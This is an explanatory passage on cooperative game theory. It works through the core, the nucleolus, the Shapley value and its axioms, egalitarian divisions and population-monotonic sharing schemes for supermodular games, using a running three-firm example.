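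In every supermodular game, the corners of the core are exactly the marginal contribution vectors. Studený and Kroupa note that one can find all the corners by listing the vector for each order in which the players can join and discarding repeats. A corner is a core division that isn't the midpoint of two other core divisions. Each marginal contribution vector is a corner because it gives the first player to join the least that any core division can, and does the same for the first two players together, the first three, and so on. If it were the midpoint of two different core divisions, one of them would have to give some such group less than this minimum.

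To show that there are no other corners, take any core division and call a coalition *tight* if it gets exactly its worth. If S and T are tight, supermodularity implies that their union and intersection are tight too. Take the longest sequence of tight coalitions, each containing the one before, from the empty coalition up to N. If each step adds one player, the division is the marginal contribution vector for that order. If some step adds two or more players, pick two of them. Every tight coalition must include both or neither, since otherwise a union and an intersection would give another tight coalition to insert at that step. One could then move a tiny amount of money from either player to the other without leaving the core, so the division isn't a corner.

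Every core division is therefore a weighted average of marginal contribution vectors. The Shapley value gives all the orders equal weight, so it is in the core of every supermodular game.

### How wide the core is

The last corner in the table gives firm 3 only 20, which is what it would earn alone, even though its links with the other two firms produce the whole surplus. Firms 1 and 2 take all 55 of that surplus. The division is still stable because firm 3 would earn no more by leaving on its own, and neither of the other firms will accept less to pair with it. The opposite corner, where firm 3 takes the whole surplus, is just as stable.

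In a supermodular game, a player's share can range from what it earns alone, if it joins first, to its added value, if it joins last. In the pairs game, where each pair of members generates one unit, ten players generate 45 units. If each player receives what it adds on joining, the first gets nothing and the tenth gets 9, although the players are identical. Similarly, Madiman notes that every coalition in a supermodular game has some core division that gives it no more than its own worth, which happens when its members join first. Stability therefore can't settle a dispute about fairness in these games, since each side can defend an extreme division as stable.

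The core is this wide because there is little competition among the members for places in the coalition. Compare what firm 3 can get at different totals:

| Total worth, z | Least firm 3 can get in the core | Most firm 3 can get in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 44 | 51 |
| 100 | 35 | 60 |
| 115 | 20 | 75 |

As total profit z rises from 91 to 115, each extra unit reduces firm 3's guaranteed share by one. When z is 91 or 100, firms 1 and 2 are partial substitutes, so if they demanded too much, firm 3 could drop one of them and still keep most of the gain. At 115 they are no longer substitutes, and firm 3 loses this protection. So supermodularity makes stable agreement easier for the group, but it can weaken the bargaining position of the member on whom the others depend most.

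According to the abstract of Shapley's 1971 article *Cores of Convex Games*, the core loses a dimension exactly when the game is *decomposable*, meaning that the players fall into separate groups that add nothing to one another. If firm 2's link with firm 3 were worth nothing, firm 2 would get 15 in every core division, and only the 24 from the other link would be left to bargain over.

### Would the threats be credible?

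A group that blocks a division might split after leaving, but Ray shows that this doesn't change the core. Suppose a coalition leaves with a plan that makes all its members better off, and a smaller group inside it then breaks away to do better still. That smaller group could have blocked the original division directly. Repeating the argument eventually leads to a group that wouldn't split further, so the core stays the same even if only such groups can block.

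But a departing member might also join players outside the group it left with, as in the bidding over the job. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's older concept, the *stable set*, allows for this. A stable set is made up of divisions of v(N) that give each player at least what it would earn alone. One such division *dominates* another if the members of some coalition all prefer it and can earn enough by themselves to cover their shares of it. A set is stable if no division in it dominates another in it, and every division outside it is dominated by one inside.

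In the job game, the three divisions in which two players get a half each and the third gets nothing form a stable set. Moving from one to another benefits only one player, who can't do the job alone. In any other division, at least two players get less than a half, and two of them would prefer to do the job together and take a half each. This game also has other stable sets, and some larger games have none.

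Shapley proved that a supermodular game has exactly one stable set, which is the core. No division dominates a core division, so any stable set must contain the whole core. It remains to show that every division outside the core is dominated by one inside it. The construction is as follows:

- Find the coalition S whose shortfall per member, (v(S) − x(S)) / |S|, is largest, where |S| is its number of members.
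- Give each of its members that amount on top of its current share, so that S now gets exactly v(S).
- Let the remaining players join S one at a time and pay them their marginal contributions.

No group within S falls short, because its shortfall per member was no larger than the increase. For groups that include later arrivals, the earlier argument about marginal contributions applies again, starting from S instead of the empty group. The new division is therefore in the core, and every member of S prefers it. For example, if the firms' shares are 55, 30 and 30, firms 2 and 3 together get 60 but could earn 66. Raising each of their shares by 3 and paying firm 1 its added value of 49 gives 49, 33 and 33, which is in the core.

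Ray criticises the stable set because it can count a division as stable even though some coalition would gain by leaving it. The justification is that the coalition's new division would be dominated in turn, but the coalition might still end up ahead after further moves. This problem doesn't arise in supermodular games, since no coalition can immediately gain by leaving a core division.

### Objections, excesses and the nucleolus

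Game theorists have proposed several other tests of a division, which can accept different divisions. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1967), in *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games*, showed that two of these tests accept only divisions in the core when the game is supermodular.

A division is in the *bargaining set* if every objection to it can be answered. One player objects to another by naming a coalition that excludes the other player and could pay all its members more than they get now. The other player answers by naming a coalition that excludes the objector and could pay its members at least their current shares, while matching the objector's offer to anyone who is in both coalitions.

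An equal split of the job passes this test, although the core is empty. If player 1 objects to player 2 by offering player 3 a half, player 2 can match the offer and keep a half, which is more than its current third. With shares of 55, 30 and 30 among the three firms, however, firm 3 can object to firm 1 by proposing that firms 2 and 3 take 33 each. Firm 1 cannot answer, because it would have to keep its 55 and pay 33 to firm 2, and those two firms earn only 40 together. Maschler and colleagues proved that in a supermodular game, every division outside the core faces an objection that nobody can answer, so the bargaining set and the core are the same.

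The other solutions depend on how close each coalition is to leaving. The *excess* of a coalition is its worth minus what its members get, so in the core no excess is positive. A division is in the *kernel* if, for every two players, the largest excess among coalitions that include the first but not the second equals the largest excess among coalitions that include the second but not the first. The two can differ only if one of the players gets just what they would earn alone. Maschler and colleagues proved that the kernel of a supermodular game lies in the interior of the core.

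The *nucleolus* is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It always selects a single division. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura's survey credits David Schmeidler with introducing it. *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 2015) credits the 1972 version of the paper by Maschler, Peleg and Shapley with proving that in supermodular games the kernel contains only the nucleolus.

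When the three firms together are worth 115, the nucleolus gives 37 to firm 1, 30.5 to firm 2 and 47.5 to firm 3. The coalitions closest to leaving are firm 1 alone and firms 2 and 3 together, and each gets 12 more than its worth. If firm 1's share were any higher or lower, one of these coalitions would be closer to leaving. Firm 2 alone and firms 1 and 3 together are the next closest, and each gets 15.5 more than its worth. In this game, the nucleolus is the centre of the rectangle and splits each link evenly.

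Peleg and Sudhölter argue that the agreement between these concepts makes the core more convincing. That agreement partly depends on players being able to transfer payoffs freely. Peleg and Sudhölter describe a game in which three players can share 300 in any way, but pairs have less freedom. A pair can give each member 105, but neither member can get more than 150, and if one gets 150, the other gets nothing. If the players are paid one at a time, in any order, and each gets the most possible given the earlier players' shares, the result is still a core division. But the core contains only three divisions, each of which gives two players 150 and the third nothing. The equal split of 100 each is in the bargaining set but outside the core. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that the core and the bargaining set coincide again under stricter versions of supermodularity, together with a technical condition.

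### Incentives to join

The abstract of Shapley's 1971 article describes supermodular games as those where players have more reason to join a coalition the bigger it already is. This is true if a newcomer receives what it adds. Firm 3 would then get 20 as the first member, 44 or 51 as the second, and 75 as the third. The remark suggests a snowball effect, with each firm that joins making membership more attractive to the others.

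But the same numbers give each firm a reason to wait. A firm that expects to receive its marginal contribution does best by joining last, while the first to join gets little or nothing. If all three firms wait to join last, the coalition may form late or not at all. A binding agreement on shares that don't depend on the order of joining would remove this incentive, if the firms could reach one.

A division in the core doesn't necessarily give players what they add. A late arrival may get only what it would earn alone, and so gain nothing by joining, however large the coalition has become. The definition of the core also doesn't cover how players come to join. Serrano notes that cooperative theory mostly takes a coalition as given and asks how its members will divide the payoff. If the core is non-empty, the grand coalition could agree on terms that give no group a reason to leave, but the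 players may not find those terms or agree on which to choose.

Existing members may also have reason to keep a newcomer out. Andreescu and Šunić point out that a rule can select a core division in every supermodular game and still leave some player preferring a smaller coalition. Suppose firms 1 and 3 start as a pair and firm 1 takes 49 of their 69. If firm 2's arrival leads to the division of 25, 15 and 75, the total rises by 46 but firm 1 loses 24, even though both divisions are in the core of their respective games.

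## The Shapley value: paying each member its average contribution

If each of the three firms received what it added when it joined, all of them would want to join last. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 doctoral dissertation contains a rule that removes this incentive. Each player receives the average of what it would add across every possible order of joining. This division is the *Shapley value*. It depends only on what the coalitions are worth, so the actual order of joining makes no difference. It is also a single division, whereas the core usually contains many.

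With the total, z, at 115, the averages over the six orders are:

- firm 1: (3 × 25 + 3 × 49) / 6 = 37
- firm 2: (3 × 15 + 3 × 46) / 6 = 30.5
- firm 3: (2 × 75 + 51 + 44 + 2 × 20) / 6 = 47.5

The payments sum to 115 in every order, so the shares do too. Firm 3 gets the most because it is in both of the profitable partnerships, even though it earns less on its own than firm 1 does.

The general formula groups together the orders in which a player joins the same coalition. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is the sum, over every coalition S that excludes i, of

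|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

Without these weights, the shares might not add up to the amount the firms have to divide. If z is 100 and each firm gets the plain average of its contributions to the four coalitions it could join (counting the empty one), the payments are 33.25, 26.75 and 43.75. They sum to 103.75, which is more than the firms have.

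The Shapley value can also be calculated from Harsanyi dividends. A group's dividend is the part of its worth that its smaller subgroups don't already produce, and the members split it equally. This gives each member its average contribution because a group's dividend appears when its last member joins, and each member is equally likely to be last. At z = 115, firm 1 gets its own 25 plus half of the 24 from its link with firm 3, for a total of 37. At z = 100, the group of three has a dividend of −15, so each firm loses 5 and the shares are 32, 25.5 and 42.5.

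At z = 115 the Shapley value is the same as the nucleolus because it splits every link equally. A coalition that leaves loses half of every link it breaks, and the remaining players lose the other half. Both groups lose the same amount, so the division is in the kernel, which in a supermodular game contains only the nucleolus. At z = 100 the group of three has a dividend of its own, and the two solutions differ.

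### Four axioms

Shapley derived the value from a list of requirements, or *axioms*, for a rule that assigns one division to every game:

- **Efficiency:** the players share exactly v(N).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the two.

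Serrano points out that "efficiency" is a slight misnomer, since in a game that isn't superadditive the players might earn more by splitting up.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. To see why, take a group T with dividend d and a game in which a coalition is worth d if it contains all of T and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are null players, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them an equal share of d. Any game is the sum of such games, one for each group with a dividend, so by additivity each player's total is the sum of its shares of the dividends.

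Serrano finds the result surprising because, with the possible exception of the null-player axiom, nothing in the list hints at marginal contributions.

### Is additivity a principle of fairness?

Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend as fair. Serrano considers it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. Suppose the three firms plan two joint projects, and firm 2 would do badly out of the first. It might reasonably ask for better terms in the second, but additivity rules this out, because each firm's payoff from the two projects combined must equal the sum of its payoffs from each project taken separately.

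Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, interprets additivity in a way that makes it more natural. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two games the players face. Additivity then means that a player's value before the toss is the average of its values in the two games. This fits Hart's view of the Shapley value as an advance assessment of what a player can expect from a game.

That interpretation assumes that the player is neutral to risk. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, showed that the Shapley value equals a player's utility for taking part in a game if and only if the player is neutral to two kinds of risk. *Ordinary risk* comes from lotteries such as the coin toss, and *strategic risk* comes from not knowing how much one will get from the other players. A large company with many partnerships may be roughly neutral to both, but a small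 one that a single bad deal could bankrupt probably isn't, so the Shapley value would overstate what the game is worth to it.

A stronger defence is that the same division follows without assuming additivity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982; final version 1985), Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with *strong monotonicity*. Under this condition, if a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's share must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

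The proof is short if we allow all games. Applying the condition in both directions shows that a player's share can depend only on its own marginal contributions. If every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero. Now add groups with non-zero dividends one at a time, and suppose the result holds for games with fewer such groups than the one at hand. There are two cases:

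- If some group with a dividend excludes player i, removing that dividend leaves i's contributions unchanged. Its share is therefore the same as in a simpler game, where it is already the Shapley value.
- Players who belong to every group with a dividend are interchangeable, so they split whatever remains equally, as they also do under the Shapley value.

Young's own proof takes more steps because it keeps every intermediate game superadditive.

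Strong monotonicity matters in practice when a partnership's prospects change, because a firm that might lose from a higher total would have little reason to help raise it. Young cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which the grand coalition's worth rises, nothing else changes, and the nucleolus gives some player less than before. The three firms show a milder version. When z rises from 100 to 115, firm 3's share under the nucleolus stays at 47.5, and the other two firms take all of the extra 15. The Shapley value gives each firm 5 more.

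Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with protection against manipulation. No coalition may gain by shifting worth among the smaller groups inside it, and none may gain from having a lower worth. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets these requirements together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Such protection seems useful for rivals, who may be able to influence what their subgroups appear to be worth.

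Hart also describes an approach, developed with Andreu Mas-Colell, that requires only one game and the smaller games inside it. It assigns each coalition a number called its *potential*, chosen so that the amounts by which the potential falls when each member leaves sum exactly to the coalition's worth. A single firm's potential is what it earns alone. The potentials of the pairs are then 40 for firms 1 and 2, 57 for firms 1 and 3, and 50.5 for firms 2 and 3. At z = 115, the potential of all three is

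(115 + 40 + 57 + 50.5) / 3 = 87.5

If firm 1 leaves, the potential falls to 50.5, so firm 1's share is 37. The same subtraction gives 30.5 for firm 2 and 47.5 for firm 3. These shares sum to 115, exactly the amount to be divided, whereas the firms' added values sum to 170.

### Why should every order count equally?

In real partnerships, some orders of joining are much more likely than others. For instance, a newspaper that owns a printing plant usually joins before the papers that want to use the plant. Arguably, the average should give the likelier orders more weight.

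However, the orders are only a way of calculating the value. They don't appear in the axioms, and splitting each dividend equally gives the same shares without them. If the plant's owner is indispensable, the coalition worths already reflect this, since no group without the owner saves anything. Also counting the likely order, in which the owner arrives first, would lower its share.

This reply still assumes that all members of a group have equal claims to the dividend they create. If a large manufacturer and a small supplier can earn a profit only by working together, the Shapley value splits that profit in half. Symmetry requires this because each adds the same amount, but one might think the manufacturer's size or the supplier's greater need should count too.

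Dropping symmetry allows for such differences. A *weighted Shapley value* gives each player a positive weight and splits every dividend in proportion to its recipients' weights. If firm 3 has twice the weight of each of the others, it gets two-thirds of each of its links, and the division at z = 115 becomes 33, 25.3 and 56.7. These divisions are also in the core of every supermodular game, according to *Constrained Egalitarianism in a Simple Redistributive Model* (Jaffray and Mongin, 2003). Stability therefore can't determine the right weights, which have to come from facts not included in the worths. Equal weights are a reasonable default when the players can't agree on any such facts.

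### Stability without supermodularity

In a supermodular game, every order of joining gives a division in the core, so the average of these divisions, the Shapley value, is in the core too. In other games, the Shapley value can be in the core even when some of the divisions it averages are not. At z = 100, for example, the two orders that begin with firm 3 give divisions outside the core. But the Shapley value gives firms 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 32, 25.5 and 42.5, so firms 2 and 3 together get 68, more than the 66 they could earn as a pair. The other pairs also get more than they could earn by leaving.

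At z = 91, where the core first becomes non-empty, the Shapley value gives the three firms 29, 22.5 and 39.5. Firms 2 and 3 together get 62, which is 4 less than they could earn as a pair, so they would leave. Each extra unit of z adds one-third of a unit to each firm's share and two-thirds to the pair's total, so z must rise by 6 to close the gap. The Shapley value is therefore in the core from z = 97 upwards, although the game is not supermodular until z = 115.

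Dehez and Pacini prove that in a superadditive three-player game, it is enough to check the pair with the largest surplus. The Shapley value is in the core exactly when

largest pair surplus ≤ total surplus − (sum of the other two pair surpluses) / 4

At z = 97, both sides equal 31. They also express the condition in terms of contributions, requiring every player's added value to be at least the average of what it earns alone and its average contribution to a single partner. Firm 1 earns 25 alone and adds an average of 37 to a single partner, so its added value must be at least 31. Unlike supermodularity, this condition lets a rise in a player's contribution in one case offset a fall in another.

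Dehez and Pacini measure how much weaker the condition is by calculating how often each property holds among superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core. They express the three pair surpluses as fractions of the total surplus and treat all possible combinations as equally likely. On this assumption, 30 percent of the games are supermodular and 64 percent have their Shapley value in the core. An earlier simulation by Toshitaka Fukiharu put the second figure between 60 and 65 percent.

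These percentages measure shares of the set of possible games, not how common each kind is in practice. Real partnerships may cluster in one part of that set, for example if most of them share a fixed cost. The calculation also applies only to three-player games. It does show that a Shapley value in the core is weak evidence that such a game is supermodular, because only about 47 percent of the games with this property are supermodular.

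The Shapley value is most likely to be unstable when players compete to fill the same role. Suppose player 1 can earn 1 by working with either player 2 or player 3, and all three together still earn only 1. As in the card game with too few black cards, the only core division gives everything to player 1. The Shapley value gives player 1 two-thirds and the others a sixth each, because each of them adds 1 only when player 1 joins first and it joins second, which happens in one of the six possible orders. But players 1 and 2 together get only five-sixths, so they could leave and share 1. Paying players their average contributions protects them from competition that would reduce their shares to zero in the core.

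### Three standards of fairness

Two other rules give a core division for the three firms at z = 115. Under *equal division of the surplus*, each firm gets what it would earn alone plus a third of the surplus of 55. The rule in Dutta and Ray's *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (1989) instead makes the final shares as equal as possible without giving any group a reason to leave.

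| Rule | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 37 | 30.5 | 47.5 | Shares of each group's dividend |
| Equal division of the surplus | 43.3 | 33.3 | 38.3 | Gains over earning alone |
| Dutta–Ray division | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 | Final shares |

Equal division of the surplus gives everyone the same claim to the gains, on the grounds that cooperation requires everyone's consent. It equals the Shapley value when there are two players, but with three it depends only on what the firms earn alone and all together, so firm 3 gets no credit for being in both profitable partnerships.

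This can make the division unstable, even in a supermodular game. If firm 2 had no profitable links, the three firms would still have a surplus of 24 from the link between firms 1 and 3. Equal division would give firm 2 8 of the 24, so firms 1 and 3 would do better without firm 2. In the original example, equal division of the surplus is in the core only if z is at least 106.5.

Dutta and Ray measure equality with the *Lorenz criterion*. One division of a given total is more equal than another if its poorest member gets at least as much, its two poorest members together get at least as much, and so on, with at least one of these amounts strictly larger. Many pairs of divisions can't be ranked this way. For example, 15, 15, 25 and 45 gives more to the poorest member than 10, 20, 30 and 40, but less to the poorest three together. Jaffray and Mongin describe a game that isn't supermodular in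 which both of these divisions are in the core and no core division is more equal than either. Dutta and Ray prove that in a supermodular game, one core division is more equal than every other core division.

Their procedure for finding it works as follows:

- Find the coalition with the highest worth per member, choosing the largest if there is a tie, and pay each member that average.
- For every group of the remaining players, calculate what it would add to those already paid.
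- Find the group that adds the most per member, pay its members that average, and repeat until everyone has a share.

At z = 115, the coalition of all three firms has an average worth of 38.3 per member, higher than any pair or single firm, so the procedure ends after one step. Suppose instead that firm 1 has an extra 30 of its own, which it adds to the worth of any coalition it joins. Firm 1 alone now has the highest average, 55, so it gets 55. The other two firms would add 90 by joining it, so they get 45 each. Firm 1's gain from cooperation falls from 13.3 to zero. The Shapley value and equal division of the surplus would both add the 30 to firm 1's share.

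This breaks a traditional requirement of game theory, that paying a player before the game should not change how the players divide the gains from cooperation. Dutta and Ray accept this because they think a concern for equality requires the rich to pay more. They apply the idea to a public good with the same costs and benefits as the shared database described earlier. Together, three members invest 3 at a total cost of 9, and each receives a benefit of 6. Suppose they start with 7, 5 and 2. The Shapley value charges each member 3, which is more than the poorest has. The Dutta–Ray division charges them 5, 3 and 1, leaving them with 8, 8 and 7 after the benefit. Charging the richest member more than 5 would leave it with less than the 8 it could achieve alone.

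Jaffray and Mongin describe the difference as one between equal treatment and equal outcomes. The Shapley value splits each group's dividend equally among its members, however much they get from elsewhere. Under the Dutta–Ray division, when no group of two or more has a negative dividend, a player who ends up with more than another gets nothing from any group they both belong to. In the example with the extra 30, firm 3 gets the whole 24 from its link with firm 1. Jaffray and Mongin think the Dutta–Ray division makes more sense ethically, especially in a version they develop that adjusts for need or merit.

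Their case is stronger for people than for companies. A household's final income matters to its welfare, but there is no obvious reason why two companies of different sizes should make the same profit. A rich company would also have little reason to join if its wealth meant that the others took the whole surplus. Outside supermodular games, the Dutta–Ray division may not exist, or may lie outside the core even when the core is non-empty.

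Experiments suggest that none of the three standards matches what people consider fair. In d'Eon and Larson (2020), *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, online participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three fictional players of a video game. They saw what each player and pair could have earned and had no stake in the result. After excluding careless responses, d'Eon and Larson had 75 participants in the first experiment and 74 in the second. In every game of the first experiment, at least a third of the participants split the gold equally. Some others chose the Shapley value or a weighted average of it and an equal split.

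The second experiment included a supermodular game in which player A could earn 10 alone and the others nothing. A and B could earn 40 together, B and C 20, and A and C 10. The Shapley value gives A and B 25 each and C 10, because B earns more with C than A does, which offsets what A can earn alone. In this game and similar ones, most participants who departed from an equal split favoured A. They seem to have given much more weight to what each player could earn alone than to what each player added to a pair.

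Overall, the participants' divisions violated the null-player axiom and additivity, but were consistent with weaker forms of monotonicity. An earlier experiment by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen found divisions that fell between an equal split and the Shapley value, but nobody in its games could earn anything alone. These results suggest that partners would need to hear the reasons for the Shapley value before accepting it as fair. They don't show that it is unfair, since participants may have found it hard to calculate or focused on the simplest numbers.

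### The cost of calculating it

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and the Shapley value can depend on the worth of every one. Ten players form 1,023 coalitions, which a computer can handle easily, but 50 players form about 1.1 quadrillion. Some games allow a shorter calculation. If all the surplus comes from links between pairs, each player gets what it would earn alone plus half the value of each of its links.

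For other games, one can estimate the Shapley value by drawing joining orders at random and averaging each player's contributions. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this method in 1960 to study the US electoral college. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, give a bound on the number of orders needed if the game is both supermodular and monotone. To estimate every share to within a fraction ε of its true value, with a probability of at least 3/4, it is enough to draw

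4n(n − 1) / ε² orders

For 50 players and an error of at most 10 percent, this requires 980,000 orders. Each order uses 50 worths, for a total of 49 million worths, a tiny fraction of the full list. Repeating the procedure and taking the median for each player makes a large error much less likely.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues later reported a mistake in their original proof and referred readers to a correct proof of a version of the theorem in Sasan Maleki's 2015 thesis. Supermodularity keeps a player's large contributions from being too rare to show up in the sample, because the player adds the most when it joins last, which happens in one of every n orders. Its contributions are never negative, so the largest is at most n times its Shapley value, s. The average of its squared contributions is then at most n × s², and their variance is at most (n − 1) × s². Chebyshev's inequality, a standard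 limit on how often an average strays far from its expected value, then gives the number of orders to sample.

A guarantee of this kind requires both monotonicity and supermodularity. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains more than half the players, or exactly half of them without player i, and 0 otherwise. This game is monotone and superadditive but not supermodular. Player i adds nothing to any coalition, so i's Shapley value is zero. If just one of the half-sized coalitions without i becomes worth 0 instead of 1, i adds 1 to that coalition and i's Shapley value becomes positive. With 50 players there are tens of trillions of such coalitions, so a sample will almost certainly miss the one that changed. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove a similar result for supermodular games that aren't monotone.

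To meet the monotonicity requirement, one can subtract from each coalition's value what its members would earn alone. This makes any supermodular game monotone, because a player's contribution to the remaining surplus starts at zero and never falls as the coalition grows. The sample then estimates each player's share of the surplus, and adding back the player's solo earnings gives the full share.

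The method also needs randomness to be efficient. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that no method without it can achieve arbitrary accuracy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power) with the number of players and 1/ε. They leave open whether such a method could efficiently achieve a fixed level of accuracy. Even with randomness, no efficient method can make the error shrink much faster than sampling does. These results concern how many worths a method must look up, so they don't depend on whether P equals NP, the main unsolved question about the difficulty of computation.

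By contrast, efficient methods can calculate the nucleolus of a supermodular game exactly and test whether a division is in the core. Liben-Nowell and colleagues suggest this is because the nucleolus usually depends on only a few coalitions, those closest to leaving. Changing the worth of any one coalition changes every player's Shapley value but is unlikely to affect the nucleolus.

Sampling also assumes that someone can supply the worth of any coalition. Computing it may take a fraction of a second for a simulated network, but for a group of companies, someone has to estimate what would happen under a partnership that has never existed. Sampling more orders does not correct errors in those estimates.

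## Sharing so that no member loses when another joins

When the three firms earn 103 together, the Shapley value is in the core, so no firm or pair could earn more by leaving. But firm 1 would have been better off if firm 2 had not joined. Firms 1 and 3 earn 69 as a pair, and the Shapley value gives them 37 and 32 respectively. When firm 2 joins, the total rises by 34, which is more than twice what firm 2 earns alone. Firm 1's share nevertheless falls by 4 to 33, while firm 2 gets 26.5 and firm 3 gets 43.5.

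Firm 1 loses because firm 2 can partly replace it as a partner for firm 3. At z = 103, the group of three has a Harsanyi dividend of −12, which lowers each firm's share by 4. Firm 3 more than recovers this through the 15.5 it gets from its new link with firm 2. Firm 1 has no link with firm 2, so nothing offsets its loss. Firm 1 loses in this way at every total from 97, where the Shapley value enters the core, up to 115. In this range the division is stable, but firm 1 would oppose admitting firm 2.

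### A stronger requirement than the core

Sharing is *population-monotonic* if no member of a coalition ever loses when someone joins. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, turned this into a condition on coalition games. A *population-monotonic allocation scheme* fixes in advance what every player would get in every coalition that might form. If p(i, S) is the payment to player i when coalition S forms, the scheme must satisfy two conditions:

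- the payments in each coalition S sum to v(S)
- p(i, S) ≤ p(i, T) for every member i of S, whenever T contains all of S

The final division under such a scheme is always in the core. The members of any coalition S share v(S) on their own, and none of them gets less in the grand coalition, so together they get at least v(S) there. The same argument applies within every smaller coalition, so such a scheme can exist only if every *subgame*, meaning the game restricted to the members of one coalition, has a non-empty core.

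The core condition applies only to a coalition's total payoff. At z = 103, firms 1 and 3 together get 76.5 after firm 2 joins, more than the 69 they earn as a pair, which satisfies the condition even though firm 1's part of the total has fallen. Andreescu and Šunić point out that a population-monotonic scheme requires that no individual member get less when another joins.

Sprumont showed that with three players, such a scheme exists if every subgame has a non-empty core. The proof starts with any core division of the grand coalition's worth. This division gives each pair at least its own worth, so one can lower the two members' payments until they sum to exactly that worth, without taking either member below its solo earnings. The pair's members receive these lower payments when the third player is absent.

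For the three firms at z = 103, the final division of 33, 26.5 and 43.5 becomes part of a scheme if firms 1 and 3 split their 69 into 33 and 36. Firm 1 then loses nothing when firm 2 joins, but only because it got less to begin with. It gets 8 of the 24 that its link with firm 3 generates, and firm 3 gets 16. Firm 1 might well object to these terms, since firm 2 may never join.

If firms 1 and 3 have already split their link evenly, it may be impossible to keep firm 1 from losing when firm 2 joins. At z = 100, firm 1's added value is 34, so every core division gives it at least 3 less than the 37 it had. Letting it keep 37 would leave 63 for firms 2 and 3, which can earn 66 without it. At z = 103, firm 1's added value is 37, and some core divisions let it keep its share, though the Shapley value is not among them.

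### Deleting the newcomers

In a supermodular game, the Shapley value itself provides a scheme. Sprumont proved this in 1990, and Andreescu and Šunić give a direct proof that compares two lists of joining orders. Take every order in which all the players can join, and delete the newcomers from each. What remains is an order of the incumbents alone. With firm 2 as the newcomer, firm 1's contributions are as follows:

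| Full order | Firm 2 deleted | Firm 1 adds, without firm 2 | Firm 1 adds, with firm 2 (z = 115) | Firm 1 adds, with firm 2 (z = 103) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| Average | | 37 | 37 | 33 |

Suppose there are n players, m of them incumbents. Each order of the incumbents appears n!/m! times in the second column, so averaging an incumbent's contributions over that column gives its Shapley value before the newcomers arrived. In any row, the players ahead of the incumbent in the full order include everyone ahead of it in the shortened order, and possibly some newcomers. If the game is supermodular, the incumbent adds at least as much to the larger group as to the smaller one. This holds in every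 row, so it holds for the averages, and the incumbent's Shapley value can't fall.

At z = 115, firm 1 gets 37 with or without firm 2, so it has no reason to keep firm 2 out or to help recruit it. Population monotonicity allows this because it guarantees only that existing members don't lose when another joins, not that they gain.

Supermodularity is sufficient for this result but not necessary. In the earlier example, any two of three players can do a job worth 1. If the third player's help raises its value to 1.5, the Shapley value gives each player 0.5 whether two or three take part, so nobody loses when the third joins. The game is supermodular only if all three together produce at least 2.

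Sprumont also showed that in a supermodular game, every core division is the division that some population-monotonic scheme gives the full group. By the deletion argument, any fixed joining order produces such a scheme. Each member of a coalition receives what they add when they join in that order, skipping anyone who is absent, and supermodularity ensures that no payment falls as the coalition grows. Every core division is a weighted average of the divisions these orders give the full group, and the same weighted average of the schemes is also population-monotonic.

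Incumbents in a supermodular game also don't need to plan for newcomers. Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels (2024), in *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games*, cite an earlier result by Getán, Montes and Rafels that a game is supermodular if and only if every population-monotonic scheme for a smaller coalition can be extended to the whole game. One way to extend it is to keep the incumbents' payments the same and give the newcomer all the value it adds. At z = 115, firms 1 and 3 would keep their 37 and 32, and firm 2 would get 46. At z = 100, the even split between firms 1 and 3 can't be extended to the whole game.

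### Rules that make an incumbent worse off

A supermodular game always has a sharing scheme in which no member loses when another joins, so if an incumbent does lose, the cause is the choice of rule. The Shapley value avoids these losses, and so does the Dutta–Ray division, according to *Population monotonic solutions on convex games* (2000), but several other well-known rules don't.

One is the *tau-value*, which Tijs introduced in 1981. In a supermodular game, it starts from what each player earns alone and adds a fixed fraction of the gap between that amount and the player's added value. The fraction is the same for everyone, and its size is whatever makes the payments sum to v(N):

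tau-value of i = v(i) + k × (added value of i − v(i))

For the three firms at z = 115, the solo earnings sum to 60 and the added values to 170, so k = (115 − 60) / (170 − 60) = 1/2. The tau-value then gives the firms 37, 30.5 and 47.5, the same as the Shapley value. Andreescu and Šunić prove that the tau-value is population-monotonic in every supermodular game with up to three players.

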